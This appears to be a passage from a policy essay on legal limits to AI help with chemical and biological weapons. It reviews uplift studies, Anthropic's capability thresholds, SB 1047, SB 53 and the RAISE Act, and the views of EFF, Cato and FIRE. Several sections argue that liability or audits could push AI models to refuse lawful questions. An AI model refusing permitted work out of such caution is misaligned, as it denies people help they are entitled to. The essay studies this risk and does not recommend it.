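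Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, and help with violence is one of several examples. Texas then sued under its own consumer-protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. These claims partly avoid the question of whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers, because they concern what OpenAI told its customers, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading claims about a product. A state can win such a case without establishing who, if anyone, speaks through a chatbot. But a win would not bar a chatbot from giving any particular answer, and a company that stopped promising safety might escape the claim.

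### How liability could affect lawful questions

Tone warns that these lawsuits may restrict AI users more than any statute. Developers who face broad liability will limit what their models say, starting with practical subjects such as which chemicals to use for cleaning a bathroom. Unlike a newspaper, which can check each sentence before printing it, an AI company cannot check millions of answers in advance, so it would have to block whole subjects. Barthold likewise argues that proposals for a legal duty of care would amount to requiring censorship, because the product consists of words.

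Neither measures how models respond to the threat of liability, but the prediction is plausible. A company may lose a great deal when it wrongly answers a murderer, but it loses little when it wrongly refuses a microbiology student, because nobody sues over the refusal. *Smith v. California* rests on similar reasoning about booksellers.

How much lawful speech would disappear depends on the liability rule. If a company had to pay for every harm connected with an answer, it would have good reason to avoid questions about explosives, toxins and much of medicine. A negligence rule would suppress less speech, but a company that cannot predict what a jury will call reasonable may still be overcautious. If a company were liable only when its staff actually knew of a user's plans, the effect would be small, because it could stop serving that user and keep answering everyone else.

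Barthold wants very strong protection for AI output, but even he allows that a plaintiff might overcome a First Amendment defense by showing that a chatbot affirmatively facilitated a suicide, though he would set a high bar for proof. He does not say whether the same is true of an attack on others, and his paper mentions illegal weapons only as something companies choose to filter out. Tone would also leave room for liability when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, because the harm comes from the agent's actions rather than from what someone read. An AI system that ordered materials or operated laboratory equipment for a would-be attacker would raise fewer free-speech problems than one that only answered the attacker's questions.

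## How much an AI system adds to what is already available

People who oppose restrictions on dangerous information often argue that it is already public. *The Progressive*'s lawyers said this about the hydrogen bomb, the Justice Department said much the same about bomb manuals in its 1997 report, and Fouchier said it about his methods. Under this argument from availability, if a determined person can get the information anyway, suppressing it prevents little harm and burdens everyone who has a lawful use for it.

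The argument depends on three premises:

- The facts are public.
- Finding the facts and putting them together is easy.
- Information is the bottleneck, not skill or materials, so a person who can already get the information gains little from another source.

Free-speech advocates often argue that information is not an attacker's main obstacle, because a recipe for a weapon is useless without skill and materials. That is a good reason not to ban the recipe, but it doesn't settle how much an AI system adds to what is already available. If an attacker mainly lacks skill, a source that teaches skill could help him even though every fact in it is in a library.

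### A book, an article and an AI system

The argument that restricting public information prevents little is strongest for a library book. Its facts are public, and banning one book leaves the others on the shelf. A book also gives limited help, because the reader still has to find the right pages, see how they fit together and make the method work, and can't ask it questions when the method fails.

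An article compiled from available sources saves the reader the work of finding and combining the information. Kidder and Bethe disagreed about how much this matters, which depends on the reader. Once the article is in print, it becomes an available source itself, and anyone who repeats it adds very little. The argument that the information is already available is therefore a stronger defense for someone who republishes the article than for its first publisher.

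An AI system can compile an article on request for someone who would not have known what to look for. It can also answer follow-up questions, examine a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. Even if every fact it uses is public, it may provide help that the user could not have found. But it may also be wrong, and its answers don't supply materials or manual skill. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the argument from availability holds for AI.

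### Measuring uplift

Uplift is a person's chance of success with the AI system minus their chance with everything else available, including other AI systems. Multiplying uplift by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes.

In an invented example, an AI system raises a trained team's chance of making a weapon from 50% to 55%, and a novice's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

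| Who tries | Chance without the system | Chance with it | Uplift | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trained teams | 50% | 55% | 5 percentage points | 0.1 |
| 10 novices | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.009 percentage points | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 novices | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.009 percentage points | 0.9 |

The system makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed and a trained team only 1.1 times as likely. But novices are so unlikely to succeed without it that ten of them add less than a hundredth as much danger as the two teams. If 10,000 novices try, they add nine times as much danger as the teams. A claim that AI makes success "ten times more likely" therefore means little without knowing how likely success was before and how many people are trying.

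The system may also change how many people try. If another 10,000 novices tried because the system made the project look feasible, the expected number of successes among all 20,000 would be two, compared with 0.1 for the original 10,000 without AI.

Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed, because no survey can count would-be attackers and researchers can measure success only on stand-in tasks. There is some evidence that people seek AI help with weapons. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news report on it carried by WDBO, Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. That wording leaves open whether the users wanted a weapon.

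### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help for novices doing biology in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no hands-on experience of the methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

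For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no technical instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI therefore did slightly worse on this measure, but a gap this small could easily be chance.

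Other results leaned towards the AI group. Its members had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

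The trial cannot rule out that AI helped. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps as separate exercises rather than as one continuous project. A novice working alone would face all of those obstacles and so be less likely to succeed than the participants, but nobody knows whether AI would help more or less with the parts the trial left out.

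The most serious limitation is the age of the models. Most of the work took place before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and developers have since released several stronger generations. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### A study of on-screen tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested models of about the same age and found a much larger effect, but all the work was done on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered difficult biology questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computing task each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

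Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
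|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the three central laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 percentage points, not significant |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 percentage points, just short of significance |
| Accuracy on screen, all tests (Zhang and colleagues) | About 5% | More than 17% | About +12 percentage points |
| Average score on one long task, with the key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.53 | No clear difference |

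The last row bears directly on the argument from availability because the AI group lost its advantage when the researchers gave every participant the published paper describing the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper changed the task from searching for information to reading it. If so, much of AI's contribution to the other tasks was finding and combining information, which a compiled article also does. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left a section out of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests.

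AI also seems to have helped by correcting participants' mistakes, which a book or article cannot do. The share of answers in which a major error had been corrected was about 37 percentage points higher with AI, although the uncertainty ranged from 6 to 67 points and other AI models classified the answers. Zhang and colleagues think these corrections may explain the gains better than the explanations and information that participants said they valued most. Only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help.

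Since both studies used mid-2025 models, their results probably differ because the tasks did. AI helped people answer questions but was much less help to people who had to handle cells and equipment. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. At least with those models, a lack of hands-on skill was still a large part of what held people back.

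### What developers report

For years the public evidence on human uplift came from very small trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) surveyed seven AI developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Groups this small can reveal only very large effects.

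Anthropic now judges its models against two thresholds, which it defines in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

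Anthropic applies the CB-1 label as a precaution. It first added protections of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training. More than a year later, it still found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce experts.

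Uplift also varies between models and users. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, one of its less capable models, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. It called its judgement on CB-2 for Mythos 5 "much less clear" than before, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A law that restricted all AI models alike would therefore restrict some that add little.

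Anthropic's outside experts score a model's uplift, or how much it adds to what is already available. Zero means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and four means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of two, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A novice may therefore be unable to catch errors in the corrections an AI gives him.

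In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was repeatedly wrong about which ideas were new and which details mattered.

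Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but is not convinced that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He also wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the threshold.

Another weakness of the estimates of time saved is that they are opinions about what people could have done without the model, and such opinions are unreliable. During the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Outside experts do much of the scoring, but the company interprets the scores, and few outsiders can repeat a test that requires a model without safeguards.

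### Whether a restriction is necessary

A court deciding whether a restriction is necessary should compare the AI system with what people could still use under the restriction. If an open-weight model gives the same answers, banning one company's chatbot may achieve little, even if the chatbot is far more useful than a textbook.

The evidence best supports a narrow rule against helping a user through a weapons project by assembling sources, adapting the method and correcting mistakes. Such a rule would target what an AI system adds and still allow most lawful questions, although some researchers who work on defences would lose useful help. A rule against repeating textbook facts would prevent almost nothing, and neither controlled study justifies putting the whole subject of microbiology off limits.

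Even to defend a narrow rule, the government could not now prove that an AI system would turn a failed attack into a successful one. A challenger would cite the main result of the laboratory trial. The government would reply that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds and that the models tested are out of date. Both points are correct, so the outcome would depend on how much certainty the court demanded. A court that gave weight to the government's judgment on national security, as the Supreme Court did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, might accept expert assessments in place of a laboratory trial.

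California's legislators had one such assessment when they passed an AI transparency bill in 2025. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, quotes a working group that the governor had convened. The group found growing evidence that AI models add to the CBRN risk from novices, citing AI companies' own reporting. It finished its work in June 2025, before either controlled study appeared.

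The government could rarely satisfy a court that insisted on a laboratory trial of current models. The trial with 153 novices took eight weeks to run and another six months to reach publication, and developers release new models faster than that. But evidence from older models does not prove that newer ones pose a danger. A legislature could make a restriction expire unless officials renew it on fresh evidence, so that a guess about one generation of models does not become a permanent rule.

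Evidence of how much an AI system adds to what is already available matters most when a rule covers people who have not stated a violent purpose. Under *Arthur*, deliberately helping someone who says he intends to kill can be a crime even if he could get the same help elsewhere.

Advocates who call the risk speculative are right that neither controlled study shows an AI system enabling anyone to build a biological weapon. But Zhang and colleagues found a large difference in on-screen tasks, so it would be wrong to say that AI adds nothing to a web search. An unmeasured risk may also be too large to ignore. A trial of 153 people would not detect a one-percentage-point rise in the success rate, but over 1,000 serious attempts that rise would mean ten more successes. Advocates can fairly reply that nobody has shown there would be even ten serious attempts.

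## What civil-liberties groups say about laws on AI weapons assistance

The main American bills on catastrophic AI risk put duties on the few companies that train the largest models, rather than listing questions that a chatbot must refuse. The bills include weapons among the disasters those companies must guard against or report on. Civil-liberties groups have commented on several of these bills, but they have written mostly about the duties and very little about the weapons clauses.

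### SB 1047 and the duty to prevent harm

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. The version both chambers passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. The first "critical harm" it listed was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that causes mass casualties. The list also included very damaging cyberattacks, crimes on a similar scale by a model acting with little human oversight, and other grave harms "of comparable severity".

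The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" such a harm, and would have barred them from releasing a model while that risk remained. It would therefore have restricted weapons assistance only indirectly. A company could have released a model containing a great deal of information about pathogens if safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

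SB 1047 also had an exemption for available information, though its wording changed in the legislature. Early versions counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", which is close to a test of weapons uplift. In its June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could just as easily have stabbed people without it. The committee's replacement exempted harm from information that people could find elsewhere.

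The final version limited this exemption to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". *My takes on SB 1047* points out that a company could still have been responsible for public information that an ordinary person could not reasonably get. A method in a specialist journal might not have been exempt, even though a trained attacker could easily find it. The exemption therefore measured uplift poorly for experts, though better for novices.

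Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. In his veto message, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He then convened the working group that later found growing evidence of CBRN risk from novices.

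### The later bills and the duty to disclose

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon. The definition covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The statute exempts information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind, according to the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

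That wording fits the evidence on uplift fairly well. It exempts a paragraph that a chatbot repeats from a textbook, but probably not an answer that combines scattered sources and adapts them to one user's project, because nobody else has published the information in that form.

SB 53's duties are lighter than SB 1047's. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It may redact details to protect public safety or national security. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

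The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* says that version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined partly as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people through a CBRN weapon. New York has since enacted the act, which the law firm Akerman described in mid-2026 as requiring developers to create and update safety plans. Akerman mentions no ban on release, so the June 2025 text may not reflect the law now in force.

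Illinois's SB 315 has the same weapons clause as California's SB 53, but would also require yearly audits by outside firms starting in 2028. It passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, but as of June 2026 Governor J. B. Pritzker had not yet signed it.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Cato Institute, in a comment on the draft, describes a similar combination of risk frameworks, transparency reports and outside reviews, and refers to "catastrophic risks" without quoting a definition.

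| Bill | Weapons clause | Duty to disclose | Duty to prevent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Making or using a CBRN weapon, with mass casualties | Safety protocol, audits, incidents | No release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | "Expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, with more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Framework, risk summaries, incidents | Only to follow its own framework | Law, September 2025 |
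| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Making or using a CBRN weapon, with at least 100 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage | Safety protocol, incidents | No release at unreasonable risk | Since enacted; see above on the release ban |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus yearly audits | Only to follow its own framework | Awaiting signature, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | "Catastrophic risks", in Cato's account | Framework, reports, outside reviews | No release ban in Cato's account | Discussion draft, 2026 |

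Suppose a company spends $200 million, excluding labour, to develop a model, then finds that it gives novices expert-level help with a chemical weapon. Its filters stop most of these answers, but not all. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to hold the model back until the remaining risk was reasonable. Under the June 2024 version of the bill, a first violation could have cost the company up to 10% of that amount, or $20 million.

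Under SB 53, the company may release the model if it publishes a summary of what it found and keeps the promises it made in its framework. If it promised to hold such a model back, releasing it would break the law, and the maximum fine would be $1 million, or 0.5% of the development cost. A company that had not made that promise could release the model without breaking any law.

Bans on release and disclosure laws also raise different First Amendment problems. A ban keeps a model and any speech it produces from the public, while a disclosure law compels the company to speak but doesn't restrict the model.

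### EFF's "support if amended"

EFF (2024) took an early position on SB 1047, writing to the chair of the state Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March 2024 that it would support the bill "if amended". It wanted the bill refocused on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. That change would have left little place for the safety rules, so EFF agreed with less of the bill than its offer of support suggests.

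In its letter, EFF objected to how the bill worked. It recognised that the bill aimed to prevent catastrophes, and wrote that assessing the risks of an AI system is "good practice and should be standard". The letter does not discuss AI help with weapons or say whether the law should require companies to stop a model from helping with a CBRN weapon.

EFF objected that parts of SB 1047 were vague. The version it read defined a safety incident partly as a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" but did not explain "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". The bill also extended "hazardous" capabilities to other threats of comparable severity, and EFF asked who would decide which threats were comparable, and by what measure. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, also called some of the language "arguably overly vague" and noted how many of the bill's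 standards depended on the word "reasonable".

Wiener replied that some openness was deliberate, because nobody could yet specify all the right safety guidelines for a field that was still changing. That is a fair reason to refer to future technical standards, but it does not explain why the list of harms was open-ended too. The final version of SB 1047 dropped the two undefined phrases but kept the clause on comparable harms. SB 53 has a closed list of harms, so EFF's objection to unnamed threats does not apply to it.

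EFF used an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to show how hard it is to define a "safe" model. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, looks like any other email. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model can't refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write any emails at all.

The comparison works for some questions about weapons. A question about growing cells looks the same whether it comes from a student or an attacker, and a model that refused all such questions would be useless to biologists. The comparison works less well for the clause in SB 53, because expert-level assistance with a weapon will often be recognisable from the conversation, especially if the user has said what he is making. EFF's example is strongest when a careful attacker hides his purpose and asks one ordinary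 question at a time.

An early version of SB 1047 would have had developers certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. EFF called criminal penalties for a mistaken certification a harsh punishment for "failing to predict the future correctly". Chamber of Progress, an industry group, added in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

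A defender of the bill could answer that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The bill also treated a developer as compliant if it made an error in good faith, reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model. EFF thought problems might take longer than 30 days to appear, which is plausible for a capability that testers discover only after release. The final bill required a "statement of compliance" and let the attorney general bring civil actions. SB 53 relies on civil penalties and exempts statements a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

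EFF wrote that developers can make their models safe but "cannot control the actions of the people who use their models". In June 2024, other opponents also complained in the *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

The final bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, the same standard negligence law applies to a company whose product a stranger might misuse. It also limited who counted as a developer. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a person who spent less than $10 million on computing power to adapt someone else's model would have had no obligations. But the original developer could still have been responsible for what others did with an open-weight model, and EFF's point about models that are already "out in the world" is strongest in that case.

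New York's legislators answered the same objection more directly. According to Gluck's comparison, the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 attributed harm inflicted by another person to a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

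Nearly every weapons case involves another person, so these conditions would have mattered a great deal and may have protected developers too well. If only one user in a million attempts an attack, a company could argue that no attack was the "probable" consequence of releasing its model, even if the model made a catastrophe more likely.

EFF also objected that SB 1047 would require computing companies to collect and keep identifying information about some customers, and to be able to shut models down. EFF feared "troublesome government control" over models with lawful uses, because the bill did not make clear when officials could demand records or a shutdown. The bill required customer checks only for those buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and SB 53 does not require them.

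**Present harms.** EFF's last objection was that a focus on long-term catastrophes "pulls attention away" from harms that AI already causes. Wiener conceded that his bill would not address all of AI's harms but called it a necessary step. Legislators can also work on more than one problem. Williams (2024) reports in *California Legislative Session Roundup*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that Newsom signed many other technology bills that September. Time and political effort are still limited, so EFF's complaint is reasonable as a view about priorities, but it is no reason to think that a weapons clause violates anyone's rights.

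EFF kept the same registered position when the bill changed, and the Assembly committee's June 2024 analysis still lists it under "support if amended". The September 2025 list for SB 53 includes EFF as neither a supporter nor an opponent, although that law dropped the customer checks, the open-ended list of harms and the shutdown requirement. In June 2026, while objecting to the export order against Anthropic, EFF conceded that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might justify limited rules, but it has not said the same about biological or chemical weapons.

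### Cato's exception for "enumerated catastrophic harms"

Cato comes closest to accepting a legal limit on dangerous answers. In its comment on the draft Great American AI Act, published shortly after the June 2026 export order, Cato wrote that the draft "does not create major new challenges for AI-powered speech", though it thought Congress was missing a chance to protect expression.

Cato's main worry is collateral censorship, which happens when a company suppresses lawful speech to avoid trouble with a regulator. Under the draft, private firms licensed by a federal agency would regularly audit the largest developers. A developer that knowingly made inaccurate statements about its risk management could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. An auditor would have to refer a company to the attorney general if it decided that the company's breach of the rules posed an imminent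 catastrophic risk. Cato expects auditors to be aggressive and companies to respond by narrowing what their models will discuss. It also warns that voluntary federal standards can become compulsory in practice if agencies require them in contracts or courts treat them as the measure of reasonable care.

Cato would require the standards to be content-neutral and to avoid suppressing content beyond "limited, enumerated catastrophic harms". A rule against weapons instructions is content-based, so it would be allowed only under that exception. Help with a biological weapon is an obvious candidate, but Cato's comment does not name any harms that the exception covers, so it leaves open whether weapons assistance is included.

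Supporters of the state laws can say that these laws already work this way. SB 53 and the Illinois bill each name three kinds of dangerous conduct by a model, including assistance with CBRN weapons. Akerman also stresses that the Illinois bill gives officials no power to decide which answers are good or bad. An auditor would check whether a company follows the policy it wrote.

This addresses the fear of direct censorship better than the fear of overcaution. An auditor may lose its reputation by missing a dangerous model but loses nothing by making a model needlessly cautious. A company could protect itself by writing a policy that requires very little, but that policy would attract criticism as soon as it was published. These bills don't require companies to report how many lawful questions their models refuse. Requiring them to publish that number would let outsiders see whether collateral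 censorship was happening.

Cato's other concern is selective enforcement. After the export order, it wrote that more safeguards are needed when one official's decision "can silence entire models", and it wants Congress to restrict the executive powers that make this possible. It also wants officials to disclose their communications with AI companies, to discourage jawboning. The draft only orders a study of the problem. Cato noted that Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced a separate bill, the JAWBONE Act, within a week of the draft's release.

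This is more a reason to pass a statute with public criteria than a reason to oppose one. A law that applies to every developer above a fixed size leaves officials less room to pick a target than an unpublished letter does. California's legislators reduced that room further by removing the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers SB 53 covers. Some risk remains because the attorney general still decides whom to sue. Fixed thresholds also have a drawback, which the Assembly committee recognised in 2024: a model trained with a tenth of the specified computing power might one day be dangerous, and the rules would not cover it until legislators changed them.

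Cato also wants broader federal preemption of state laws. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, which Cato considers too narrow to prevent a patchwork of rules. Ideally, Cato would rely on industry practice and existing law as courts apply it, so its preference for enumerated harms is a suggestion for improving this draft, not an endorsement of new AI legislation.

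### FIRE and existing law

FIRE believes that most of the necessary law already exists. In an early 2025 statement on AI bills, it wrote that liability for unlawful acts "properly falls on the perpetrator of those acts", not on the tools the perpetrator used to get information or communicate. In testimony to Kentucky legislators in January 2026, Coleman recommended narrow amendments to existing statutes where they need clarifying. He also objected to requiring users to identify themselves before using an AI system. Neither the statement nor the testimony mentions weapons.

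The laws FIRE lists include those on fraud, forgery, defamation and discrimination. Laws that apply only after someone has acted give much weaker protection against catastrophic weapons than against these offenses. A court can order a fraudster to repay the victim, and the threat of that order deters other people. But no defendant could pay for the harm from an attack that kills thousands, and an attacker who expects to die may not care about prison.

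Existing law also has a gap concerning companies, since the 1999 statute on weapons instruction probably would not apply to one whose chatbot taught a would-be killer while no employee was reading. FIRE might not consider this a gap, since it thinks responsibility belongs with the attacker. But it is open to some new laws. In its article on the 2026 legislative session, FIRE wrote that where gaps truly exist, a legislature's response should be "narrow, precise, and focused on actionable conduct". A ban on helping a user who has announced a plan to build a weapon might fit that description. FIRE has not said whether it does, although one of its writers has distinguished general information about crime from coaching someone through a particular crime.

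FIRE's objection to holding companies liable for what users do is aimed at broader bills than SB 53. SB 53 lets the state penalise a company for its own acts: failing to publish a document, misleading the public, not reporting an incident or ignoring its own framework. A user's attack may reveal one of these failures, but the company is not penalised for the attack itself.

### Compelled speech

A disclosure law is more vulnerable to FIRE's objection to compelled speech. FIRE raised this objection in early 2025 against the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), a bill about "algorithmic discrimination". It said making developers publish regular risk reports would raise First Amendment concerns if the reports covered a model's expressive output. It cited a 2024 federal ruling against a similar requirement for social media platforms.

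Akerman answers this kind of challenge in its discussion of the Illinois bill. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception. The Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that made social media companies reveal their opinions on contentious issues, such as what counts as hate speech. Akerman thinks the Illinois disclosures look much more like facts. They would describe a company's safety procedures, auditors' findings and any incidents.

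Colorado's experience supports the distinction. A 2024 Colorado law required developers to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and the AI company xAI sued, arguing that its definition of discrimination forced the company to take sides in a political dispute. The state repealed the law before it took effect. FIRE's complaint about TRAIGA also concerns discrimination. Companies and legislators disagree about which kinds of unequal treatment are unjust, but they agree that a nerve-gas attack would be wrong.

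Still, a report on weapons risk is not purely factual. The number of test questions a model answered is a fact, but deciding whether those answers amount to "expert-level assistance" takes judgement. Anthropic has found it hard to say with confidence whether some of its own models have crossed a similar threshold. The subject is also somewhat controversial. Chamber of Progress told California's senators in 2024 that the threats behind SB 1047 were imagined, although Akerman writes that nobody appears to dispute the importance of having a policy on these risks. A court might also treat these reports differently because they are meant to protect the public at large, whereas *Zauderer* was about misleading customers.

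One large advantage of these laws over the ones courts have rejected is that they let a company state its own conclusion, including that its model poses no serious risk. A requirement to describe procedures and test results would probably survive a challenge. A law would be much more vulnerable if it required companies to endorse the state's estimate of the danger, but neither SB 53 nor the Illinois bill does this.

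Defenders add that the burden is small because companies already publish this kind of material. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener says SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Anthropic supported the bill partly because competition might otherwise tempt companies to disclose less. This is a good answer to complaints about the burden, but it doesn't answer the constitutional objection, because a person who speaks voluntarily can still object to being ordered to speak.

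### Prior restraint

Chamber of Progress, an industry group, made the clearest prior-restraint objection to SB 1047, arguing that code is speech and that the bill would restrain its creation. EFF, FIRE and Cato did not make this argument in the statements described here, although EFF has made it against export licences.

The Assembly committee replied in June 2024 that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". That was only partly true of the version then before it, which from 2028 would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model, much like a licence. The final bill replaced the certificate with a yearly audit. Under that version, a company would have decided for itself whether its model was safe enough to release, and the attorney general would have had to go to court to show that the company was wrong.

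Mowshowitz writes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. It also restricted distribution by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. This ban resembled a subsequent punishment more than a licensing rule, since no official had to approve anything in advance. But the June version also let the attorney general ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights, in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If weights are speech, such an order would raise the same problem as the *Progressive* injunction, because it would stop their future distribution.

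SB 53 avoids this difficulty because it does not forbid any release. That helps it in court, but it also means the law does not stop a company that honestly reports a serious danger from releasing the model anyway.

### Groups with no stated position on weapons assistance

The ACLU has urged caution about loosening AI rules without taking a position on weapons assistance. In September 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked senators to reject a provision that would let companies seek waivers from financial regulations to test AI products. Its policy counsel, Jina John, pointed out that AI leaders were warning of catastrophic risks and asking Congress to regulate. The ACLU's own concerns were privacy, consumer protection and discrimination. The statement shows that the ACLU does not oppose all AI regulation, but John's remark is not an endorsement of limits on what a chatbot may say about weapons.

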